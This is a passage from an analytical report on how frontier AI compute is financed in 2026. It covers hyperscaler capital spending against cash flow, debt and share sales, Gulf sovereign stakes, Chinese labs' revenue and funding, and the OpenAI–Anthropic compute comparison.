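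The maximum is a matter of judgment. Search and cloud customers need many of Google's new servers, so DeepMind probably gets no more than half. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so its lab could get more, perhaps three-quarters. Applied to the two companies' plans for 2026, these limits give very wide ranges:

| $ billion | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Assumed share for the lab | Amount for the lab | Yearly cost of the added compute |
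|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 200 | 10% to 50% | 20 to 100 | 4 to 22 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | About 140 | 20% to 75% | 28 to 105 | 6 to 23 |

The last column converts up-front spending to a yearly cost, using Epoch AI's ratio of $8.5 billion a year for each $38 billion spent, to make it easier to compare with a renter's bill. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. But the table covers only compute added that year, not what the labs already had or what their parents rent from others, so either lab could be well behind OpenAI or close to it.

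### Epoch AI's forecast and the third-quarter results

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the combined operating cash flow of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their combined capital expenditure, measured as cash payments for property and equipment. It took quarterly figures from the companies' US securities filings and fitted a constant growth rate to each total from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital expenditure was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

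At those rates, capital expenditure grows by 38% a year relative to operating cash flow. A company spending 72% of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure would reach 100% a year later and 138% a year after that. By then, more than a quarter of its capital expenditure would have to come from reserves, lenders or shareholders.

Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation, not a full forecast. A different starting date for the cash flow trend moved the crossing to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for seasonal patterns delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch AI also projected a date for each company:

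| Company | Projected crossing | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Capital expenditure was 174% of operating cash flow in the year to May 2026 |
| Amazon | Around mid-2026 | Free cash flow was down to $1.2 billion for the 12 months to March 2026 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow of −$5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and −$9.1 billion in the third |
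| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Free cash flow of −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Analysts still expected positive free cash flow in July 2026 |

The Oracle and Amazon figures come from The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters analysis. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's a year earlier. That quarter was Meta's first with negative free cash flow since it listed in 2012, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's First Negative Free Cash Flow Quarter Since Its 2012 IPO* (2026).

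Alphabet's and Meta's capital expenditure grew faster than the 70% trend in the third quarter, while their operating cash flow growth was below 23%. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose 114% from a year earlier and its operating cash flow fell 13%. Meta's capital expenditure rose 80% and its operating cash flow rose 9%. Together, the two companies' capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow by $11 billion. Oracle already had a shortfall and Amazon had almost no cash to spare, so the five companies as a group avoided a shortfall only if Microsoft's surplus covered nearly all of the others' combined deficit.

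Part of Alphabet's shortfall was due to timing. Customers' unpaid bills, tax payments, unsold stock and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without them, operating cash flow would have been about $60 billion, enough to cover the $51.4 billion of capital expenditure. That would still not be enough for the next quarter, when Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan for the year. Meta has to spend at least $49 billion in that quarter, and its operations produced $36 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

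### How the companies filled the gap

Alphabet and Meta first stopped buying back their own shares. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first nine months of 2026. Meta spent $26.2 billion in 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. This freed tens of billions of dollars a year without bringing in new investors.

The five companies' new debt then rose from 9% of capital expenditure in their 2024 financial years to 32% in the 12 months to mid-2026, according to FactSet (2026), and their total debt reached about $700 billion. Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter.

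In June 2026 Alphabet also raised money by selling shares, which large technology companies had not done for years. FactSet calls the $84.75 billion sale the largest ever by a company that was already listed. It had two parts:

- Alphabet sold $44.75 billion of shares for general purposes, including AI. The investment company Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion of them. Some of the rest were preferred shares, which pay a dividend and later convert into ordinary ones.
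- It planned to sell another $40 billion gradually at market prices, mainly to cover taxes on shares it gives to employees. Alphabet would otherwise have paid those taxes from its own cash, so this part also helps pay for data centers, though less directly.

Alphabet's (2026) half-year accounts show where its money went:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| **Sources** | |
| Operating cash flow | 84.9 |
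| New debt, minus repayments | 51.0 |
| New shares | 49.6 |
| Other | 3.8 |
| **Uses** | |
| Capital expenditure | 80.6 |
| Acquisitions | 33.7 |
| Stakes in private companies, minus sales | 20.4 |
| Dividends and employee share awards | 17.3 |
| Added to cash and securities | 35.0 |
| Other | 2.2 |

Over those six months Alphabet's operations still produced more than it spent on data centers and equipment. The $100 billion from lenders and shareholders let it buy other companies, build up reserves and invest in private companies, probably including Anthropic, at the same time.

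Companies can also rent data centers instead of owning them. In October 2025, Meta moved its Hyperion data center in Louisiana into a $27 billion joint venture, 80% owned by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl, and agreed to lease it back. The five hyperscalers have about $820 billion of lease commitments that don't yet appear as debt on their balance sheets, according to FactSet.

### Less cash for other developers

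Amazon, Google and Microsoft had plenty of spare cash when they paid for much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's early compute. Amazon no longer has much to spare, with $1.2 billion of free cash flow in a year. It could owe the two developers up to another $55 billion if both meet its conditions, and it would have to cover nearly all of that by borrowing, selling shares or using its reserves.

Amazon can still borrow. Investors offered 2.5 times as much as it wanted for a recent $25 billion bond, down from 3.2 times in March. The hyperscalers other than Oracle have debts of about one year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or less. S&P rates Oracle one step above speculative grade, largely because of its obligation to build for OpenAI.

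The need for credit will probably grow. According to Reuters figures reported by The Next Web, the five companies' annual capital expenditure would rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their annual operating cash flow would rise by $340 billion. Their combined free cash flow would therefore be $194 billion lower in 2027 than in 2025, before any investment in other developers.

A hyperscaler short of cash can cut new investments in outside developers more easily than its own building program. Alphabet has already signed $1.08 trillion of commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), about six years of its operating cash flow at the current rate. But it may want to keep deals that bring in cloud sales.

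A cut in new investment would hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic, because in December OpenAI was still looking for investors while Anthropic had plenty of cash. FactSet also warns that the hyperscalers depend heavily on these two developers as customers.

### Google as Anthropic's rival and supplier

Google is in a harder position than Amazon because it also has to supply its own frontier lab. It both backs Anthropic and competes with it, a conflict that matters most when chips are scarce, and Google is short of them. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet has been renting expensive capacity from other cloud companies because it can't build fast enough. Yet Alphabet also sells its TPU chips to outside customers, and FactSet names Anthropic and Meta as the first large ones.

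These sales use cash as well as chips. Alphabet's inventory, mainly TPU systems and consumer devices, grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. That increase is larger than Alphabet's free cash flow deficit for the third quarter.

Google profits from selling cloud services to Anthropic. Its cloud business had an operating margin of 36% in the third quarter. If Anthropic's purchases, which average about $17 billion a year, earned the same margin, they would bring Google about $6 billion a year. Google also owns a stake in Anthropic, which protects it if Claude beats Gemini.

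But that protection is small compared with what Google could lose. Through its 13.4% stake, Google recovers about 13 cents of each dollar of value that moves from Gemini to Claude, plus its profit on the extra compute. Search revenue is running at about $250 billion a year, 15 times Anthropic's average yearly purchases. If Google saw Claude as a threat to search, it would have a strong reason to give DeepMind the scarce chips first, as far as its contracts allow. So far it has kept selling to Anthropic, which suggests it either doesn't see that threat or expects Anthropic would find chips elsewhere anyway.

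### Can shareholders rein in the spending?

Shareholders have several reasons to object. They have lost their buybacks, and new shares reduce their stake in the company. Meta's operating profit fell 37% in the third quarter, to $13.0 billion. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the drop to legal settlements as well as AI spending. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after the results. Alphabet's fell more than 11% in after-hours trading on October 28.

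Cash from Alphabet's operations still covered 82% of its capital expenditure in the quarter, so the analyst Luke Lango overstated the change when he told clients that the company was now using shareholders' money instead of its own cash to build for AI. Investors had other complaints, including weak growth in search.

Falling share prices have not reduced spending so far. Local 10's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) describes a similar fall in October 2025. Three months later Meta announced capital expenditure of $115–135 billion for 2026, and it has since raised the range to $135–145 billion. Alphabet raised its plan from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion during 2026, and Gerut gives $300 billion as the expected figure for 2027. Meta has given no figure for 2027, which could be an early sign of caution, but it says it will "continue investing aggressively".

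Shareholders can't easily vote for a change either. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and the founders hold about half at Alphabet. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta is creating a class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Meta may need hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a filing described in *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (EconoTimes, 2026).

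If Meta raises that much, its share price will matter more, because each fall will make the new money more expensive. Selling shares has cost Alphabet little. It sold $30 billion of ordinary shares in the second quarter of 2026, and its share count rose by less than 1%, including shares given to employees.

Investors may have more influence over who uses the compute than over how much the companies build. Meta's shares rose 17% in about two weeks in July 2026 after reports that it might sell spare computing power to outside customers. Zuckerberg had said that a cloud business was "definitely on the table". If shareholders keep rewarding such plans, Meta could build at the same rate but rent more of its chips to rival developers, leaving fewer for its own lab.

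## Gulf sovereign funds and Chinese developers

A government may pay for AI compute even when it expects a poor financial return, because it wants an AI industry at home or influence over one abroad. A developer that has fallen behind might therefore still raise money after private investors stop funding it. Gulf states have bought shares in American developers, while the Chinese state supports domestic developers and chipmakers.

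### Gulf stakes in American developers

The most active Gulf investor is MGX, which the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in Abu Dhabi in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign fund, and Humain is an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. Fortune (2026) lists the xAI investments below, and Quartz (2026) and EnterpriseAM list most of the others.

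| Date | Investor | Developer | Whole round ($ billion) | Investor's own amount | Developer's position by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | QIA and the Oman Investment Authority | xAI | 6 | Not disclosed | Follower |
| March 2025 | MGX | OpenAI | 40 | Not disclosed | Leader |
| September 2025 | QIA | Anthropic | 13 | Not disclosed | Follower |
| January 2026 | MGX | xAI | 20 | Not disclosed | Follower |
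| February 2026 | Humain | xAI | 20 | $3 billion | Follower |
| February 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | 30 | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Follower |
| March 2026 | MGX | OpenAI | 122 | Under $12 billion | Leader |
| May 2026 | MGX | Anthropic | 65 | Not disclosed | Leader |
| November 2026 | Investors from the UAE | OpenAI | 11 so far | Not disclosed | Follower |

MGX was discussing the February amount shortly before the round closed, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). The $12 billion limit for March is the combined contribution of MGX, Microsoft and several others. HUMAIN announced its own figure, which was 15% of xAI's round, and its stake became SpaceX shares after the merger.

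Mubadala also bought about $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, according to press reports at the time. The seller was the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so Anthropic received none of the money.

MGX seems to want a stake in whichever developer wins, rather than to prefer followers. Three of its five investments in the table went to the developer that led in revenue at the time, and it owns part of all three companies. QIA and Humain backed only followers, but they made just three of these investments, and one was in Anthropic, which took the lead a few months later.

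Gulf funds mostly bought shares in large rounds alongside private funds, and did not usually step in where private investors had refused. The most likely exception is OpenAI's autumn 2026 round, which investors from the UAE helped to lead while other backers hesitated. But the private firm Coatue led it with them, and the $11 billion that OpenAI had collected by early November would pay for less than three months of its compute. The Emirati investors may also have just liked the price, which OpenAI had already cut.

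### Gulf money and the compute bills

MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Ben's Bites' *A look at MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment vehicle*. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At the $50 billion a year that Brockman forecast, $10 billion would cover about ten weeks of OpenAI's spending. Humain's $3 billion would cover 17 days of capital expenditure at SpaceX's AI division, based on its third-quarter rate.

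MGX can also draw on other investors' money. In July 2026 it closed a fund with $49 billion of commitments, against a target of $45 billion, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*. That would pay for about a year of OpenAI's compute, but AI developers will get only part of it because the fund's 14 investments include TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

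In the two-developer calculation above, a follower with half the leader's revenue needed $15 billion of outside capital in the first year and $45 billion in the third. MGX could not provide that at its planned rate of spending, even if it gave everything to one developer.

### Data centers in the Gulf

A Gulf fund can provide more compute by building data centers than by buying shares, because lenders will add to its money. However, the developer then gets compute in only one place and usually pays rent for it. If investors put up about 35% of the cost, as in xAI's chip lease, $10 billion from a Gulf fund would support about $29 billion of building, enough for roughly three-quarters of a gigawatt.

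Humain and xAI have agreed to develop 500 megawatts of data center capacity in Saudi Arabia. At the typical price given by Epoch AI, that would cost about $19 billion, over six times what Humain invested in xAI. In May 2025 OpenAI and G42 announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi called Stargate UAE, with Oracle and Nvidia among the partners. They planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

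MGX also pays for data centers elsewhere and helped buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers. It projects more than 8 gigawatts of AI infrastructure, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Doubles Down on AI*. Building that much would cost about $300 billion, so partners and lenders would have to provide most of the money.

### US approval and developers' doubts

Gulf data centers need advanced American chips, and the US government decides how many they can have, so a Gulf fund with the money, land and electricity for a data center may still have to wait for a license. In November 2025 the government allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to press reports at the time. That would fill at most about a third of a 500-megawatt site.

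The US government can also block or restrict foreign purchases of stakes in sensitive companies through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The committee is most concerned with deals that give a foreign government control, a board seat or access to technology. A small stake without such rights is therefore easier for a Gulf state to buy, but it is hard for a Gulf state to become the main backer of an American follower, as Musk was for xAI.

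Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He regretted that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without that money.

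Amodei wanted the investors to have no say in the company, but he conceded in the message that they could gain some influence simply because Anthropic would hope they would invest in later rounds. He still opposed building large training data centers in the region, since authoritarian governments could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies.

Anthropic probably needed Gulf money less than Amodei expected. If MGX invested less than $1 billion in February 2026, it provided at most about 3% of the round. QIA's investment and MGX's second may have been larger, but Anthropic raised so much from cloud companies and private funds that it could probably have replaced both.

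### What Chinese developers earn

Epoch AI's *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* (October 2026) found that six leading Chinese firms together earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The figures by company come from 张's summary, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*.

| Developer | Annualized AI revenue ($ billion) | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 4.0 | Advertising, e-commerce and bank loans |
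| Alibaba | 2.4 | E-commerce and cloud services |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.8 | Hong Kong share sale |
| Moonshot AI | 1.0 | Private investors |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | Its founder's hedge fund, then outside investors |
| MiniMax | 0.8 | Hong Kong share sale |
| Total | 11.0 | |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 105.0 | |

The ByteDance and Alibaba figures mainly cover sales of model access and leave out some other AI income. The DeepSeek estimate is also uncertain, and the research firm Rhodium Group puts it at only $0.5 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Neither problem changes the overall picture much.

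Chinese models have many users, but they are cheap. Most of the leading ones cost $0.04 to $0.50 per standard task, compared with $2 to $4 for the best Claude models, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026).

Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so other companies can run the models and sell access to them. When Z.ai released GLM 5.3 Flash in August 2026, Z.ai handled 88% of the model's traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter. Twenty days later, 26 competitors were also serving the model, and Z.ai's share had fallen to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models. Because other companies collect most of the revenue from these developers' best models, the loop from better AI to more revenue to more compute is weak for them.

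### ByteDance and Alibaba

ByteDance pays for AI mainly out of its older businesses, as Google and Meta do. Its video app Douyin earns an estimated 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) a day from advertising, while its chatbot Doubao, with over 200 million daily users, brings in less than 1 million yuan. Alibaba's AI applications division lost 14 billion yuan on revenue of 3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. The company still raised its capital expenditure by 60% in the third quarter, to 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), as Chan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

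The older businesses are under strain, though. Profit from Alibaba's e-commerce division fell 44% in its 2026 financial year, mainly because of a price war. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing* calculates that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and −16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026.

Big Chinese companies fill such gaps more with bank loans than with bonds. Banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors, and they like data centers as collateral. The loans are also cheap. Tencent's long-term yuan loans carried a typical interest rate of 2.8% in 2025, while the five American hyperscalers paid about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. In September 2026, ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 banks outside mainland China.

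### Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek

The independent labs have no older business to support them and few assets to borrow against, so they sell shares. Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about $560 million and $620 million, according to press reports. Both needed the money to cover losses. In 2025, Z.ai lost $680 million on revenue of $105 million, and MiniMax had an adjusted loss of $250 million on revenue of $79 million, according to Fortune (2026). In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for research and training, 2.7 times its revenue, according to Epoch AI.

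Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The 2026 total is about six times the four labs' combined annualized revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic raised roughly $182 billion in their large private rounds of early 2026, which is 1.7 times their combined annualized revenue.

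| | Four Chinese labs | OpenAI and Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue ($ billion) | 4.6 | 105 | 23 |
| Outside capital, 2026 before the autumn ($ billion) | 27 | 182 | 7 |

For each dollar of revenue, then, investors gave the followers more than three times as much. The American pair still raised $155 billion more.

DeepSeek is the clearest case of a developer whose funding did not depend on sales. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, first paid for it with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades Chinese shares. In DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in 2026, Liang personally provided about 20 billion of the 50 billion yuan, according to China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026). Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion.

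In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*). The two rounds together brought in about $23 billion, less than half of what OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes Liang as saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models."

This funding depends on the stock market even when the lab is not publicly listed. Private investors value Moonshot by what its shares might sell for in a future listing, and High-Flyer makes its money from trading. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, fell 43% between late July and late November 2026. DeepSeek raised its $16 billion during that decline, so investors had not lost interest in the strongest labs, though a weaker lab might have found it much harder to raise money.

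### What the Chinese state pays for

Rhodium Group estimates that state funds and related institutions provide about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. Much of this money comes through guidance funds, which governments set up to invest in industries they want to develop. State investors have led some of the largest AI funding rounds, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

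The Chinese state funds chips far more readily than models. Since 2023, government funds have supplied 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have supplied another 14%. The government's direct share is about 30% in AI cloud services, while private investors provide most of the money for models and applications. Huxiu suggests this is because chips and servers can serve as collateral for a loan, whereas a lab's value lies mostly in its researchers.

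DeepSeek has received some state money. China's national AI fund joined its first outside round and supplied at most 15 billion yuan, the amount left after contributions from Liang, Tencent and CATL. Two state-controlled telecom companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, joined the second round, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek did not need a state rescue, since it had more willing investors than it first sought.

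The evidence of such help is better for less prominent companies. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* found that government funds had put $912 billion into strategic industries, including AI, over a decade. They invested in poorer regions that private funds avoided, and they tended to choose firms that had produced less software. Those firms then grew faster than the ones private funds had chosen. But the government funds may have picked firms with more room to grow, and helping a small software company costs far less than paying for frontier training.

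### Why money does not buy enough chips

A simple formula shows how money and export controls interact. Let *M* be a country's budget for AI chips, *p* the price of a chip, and *Q* the number of chips its companies are able to buy. The number they get is

*chips = min(M / p, Q)*

If *Q* is the smaller term, one developer can use extra money to outbid another for chips, but the country as a whole gets no more compute.

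The United States began cutting China off from the best AI chips in 2022. Tencent had plenty of cash, but Rhodium Group reports that its capital expenditure drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips. In 2026 Chinese factories made more chips and Nvidia's H200 became easier to buy. Tencent's investment nearly tripled in the second quarter, to 53 billion yuan, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland. Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments.

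Companies could get around part of the restriction by renting American chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, the US government tightened the rules on this, as Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies now have to identify who uses their chips, and exporters face extra licensing requirements for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Alibaba warned that the rules could affect its plans for overseas data centers.

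State investment in chip factories can raise *Q*, which gives the Chinese government a good reason to fund them instead of labs. But new factories take years to build, and their chips have to match what American developers can buy.

Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, while American data center investment will be around $800 billion. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the estimate, told *The New York Times* that lack of finance "will be probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. This is consistent with Tencent's experience, because once a company can buy chips, it soon has to find the money for them. Even if the United States lifted every restriction, Chinese companies would need another $660 billion a year to match American spending, about 25 times what the four independent labs raised in the first eight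 months of 2026.

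## Comparing revenue gaps with compute gaps

In 2024 OpenAI had almost ten times Anthropic's revenue but spent only about 2.4 times as much on compute. By the middle of 2026 Anthropic had more revenue, but OpenAI was still spending more on compute. In both years, investors' money let the company with less revenue spend much more on compute, relative to its rival, than its revenue alone would have allowed.

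### OpenAI and Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI revenue ($ billion) | 2.0 | 3.7 | 13.1 | 35 |
| Anthropic revenue ($ billion) | 0.09 | 0.4 | 4.6 | About 54 |
| OpenAI compute spending ($ billion) | About 1.8 | About 5.7 | 16 | 50 |
| Anthropic compute spending ($ billion) | 0.4 | 2.4 | 7.3 | About 29 |
| OpenAI capacity at year's end (gigawatts) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 5 to 6 |
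| Anthropic capacity at year's end (gigawatts) | – | – | 1.4 | 3 to 6 |

The first and last columns are the least certain. The 2023 revenues are year-end run rates, based on You and Bye's combined total of $2.1 billion and InterCapital's figure of $87 million for Anthropic. Anthropic's 2023 compute spending comes from You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for Epoch AI. OpenAI's is calculated backward from its 2025 level, using You's estimate that its spending triples each year. For 2024, Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

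For 2026, OpenAI's figures are a revenue forecast and a plan to spend $50 billion on compute. Anthropic's figures combine nine months of results with a fourth-quarter estimate based on October's annualized revenue and third-quarter compute spending.

The ratios below divide OpenAI's figure by Anthropic's throughout, so a number below 1 means that Anthropic was ahead:

| OpenAI divided by Anthropic | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
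|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 23 | About 10 | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Compute spending | 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Capacity at year's end | – | – | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.0 |

Outside capital had its largest effect in the early years, when Anthropic's revenue was tiny and Amazon and Google were paying for its compute. In 2025 Anthropic cut the revenue ratio by more than two-thirds, but the spending ratio hardly moved. The spending ratio fell further in 2026, when Anthropic's customers were paying for all of its compute. So investors kept Anthropic within reach of OpenAI, and revenue from its own sales then paid for much of its catching up.

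The capacity ratio for 2025 is lower than the spending ratio, probably because Anthropic's spending rose late in the year. Chips added late in the year count in full toward capacity on December 31 but add only a few weeks of rent to the year's bill. The capacity ratio also relies on OpenAI's estimate of 1.4 gigawatts for Anthropic. The investment research firm 22V Research (2026) estimates that Anthropic had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which would make the two companies level.

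### How long OpenAI kept its compute lead

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). OpenAI has not published a figure for the same quarter, but its other results limit what that figure could be. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports revenue of $10 billion and a loss of $10.9 billion before stock-based pay, so OpenAI's costs excluding stock-based pay were $20.9 billion.

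| Basis for the estimate | OpenAI's compute spending, third quarter ($ billion) | Ratio to Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Every cost except stock-based pay (a ceiling) | 20.9 | 2.1 |
| Average pace needed to spend $50 billion in 2026 | About 14 | 1.4 |
| Same share of total costs as in 2025 (47%) | 11 | 1.1 |

The middle estimate allows for a slow start to the year. OpenAI used only about $9.4 billion of cash for all purposes in the first quarter, so most of the $50 billion had to come later.

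OpenAI therefore probably still spent more on compute than Anthropic in the third quarter, with about 60% of Anthropic's revenue. Its lead in the second quarter is more certain. The margins reported by 金融界 imply that OpenAI had revenue of about $6.7 billion that quarter and costs of $16.8 billion before stock-based pay. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute, so OpenAI spent less only if compute made up less than a third of its costs.

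That means OpenAI kept spending more on compute than Anthropic for about six months after it lost the revenue lead. Its lead in compute spending may not last much longer. The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX will alone rise from about $5 billion a quarter to more than $9 billion once Anthropic has all the capacity it has ordered, which would take Anthropic's total compute spending to about $14 billion a quarter. OpenAI's spending was rising too, so it could stay ahead into 2027.

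### OpenAI's memo to investors

In April 2026, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI had identified over 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have 30 by 2030. OpenAI expected Anthropic to have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later, and described its lead as "materially ahead and widening".

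OpenAI had an obvious reason to make Anthropic look small, and the estimates soon looked too low. Within weeks, Anthropic had signed large deals with Amazon, Google and SpaceX. In May, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that each company would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. By September, Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in 11 months, on top of the 1 to 2 gigawatts it already had, according to 龙 in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. That was still about half of OpenAI's target for 2030, though a target is less firm than a signed contract.

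The two companies' contracts are now close in value. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic, including optional amounts. At least $442 billion of Anthropic's total is non-cancellable, but OpenAI has not disclosed the cancellation terms for most of its total.

The memo also argued that a shortage of compute would eventually hold back Anthropic's products. Anthropic did run short. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes frequent outages and tighter usage limits at Anthropic that spring. Kim expected OpenAI's extra capacity to bring it much more revenue than Anthropic. But Anthropic's revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters, while OpenAI's rose by about three-quarters. For at least two quarters, the compute lead OpenAI had bought with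 investors' money did not win back the revenue lead.

This is a problem for followers that rely on outside capital. In the feedback loop that You and Bye describe, compute leads to better AI, which leads to revenue. If the extra compute doesn't raise a follower's revenue, its backers have to cover the same gap again the next year.

### The cost of holding the ratio for another year

The formula from the two-developer calculation, *C = sR + X*, can be used to estimate roughly how much outside capital OpenAI would need in 2027 to keep spending 1.7 times as much on compute as Anthropic. This assumes Anthropic spends 54% of its revenue on compute, as in the 2026 estimates above, and adds no outside capital. OpenAI's share is harder to choose because its other costs left only about 14% of revenue for compute in 2026, but that share should rise if sales grow faster than salaries. The table therefore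 shows results for OpenAI at both 14% and Anthropic's 54%, with both companies' revenues either doubling or tripling.

| 2027, $ billion | Revenues double | Revenues triple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue | 108 | 162 |
| Anthropic compute spending | 58 | 87 |
| OpenAI revenue | 70 | 105 |
| OpenAI compute spending needed | 100 | 150 |
| Outside capital needed if *s* is 14% | 90 | 135 |
| Outside capital needed if *s* is 54% | 62 | 93 |

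As in the earlier calculation, the amount needed grows with both companies' revenues. Doubled revenue is not an especially high assumption for Anthropic, because its annualized revenue was already $81 billion at the end of October.

OpenAI expects to burn $40 billion in 2027, well below every figure in the last two rows, so it apparently does not plan to maintain the ratio. Adding its forecast revenue of $105 billion gives total cash spending of $145 billion. If $30 billion to $45 billion of that went to costs other than compute, OpenAI would have $100 billion to $115 billion left for compute. That is 1.1 to 1.3 times what Anthropic would spend if its revenue tripled.

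Anthropic could also use the money it raised in 2026. If it added $50 billion from its reserves, it would spend $137 billion and overtake OpenAI. To match that, OpenAI would have to burn at least $22 billion more than planned, and it found it hard to raise even $20 billion in late 2026.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates the compute of five American developers at the end of 2025. Most of them don't say what chips they use, so the estimates are based on power capacity, spending and press reports. Epoch AI ran its model on many combinations of the uncertain inputs and reports the range that contains the middle 90% of the results.

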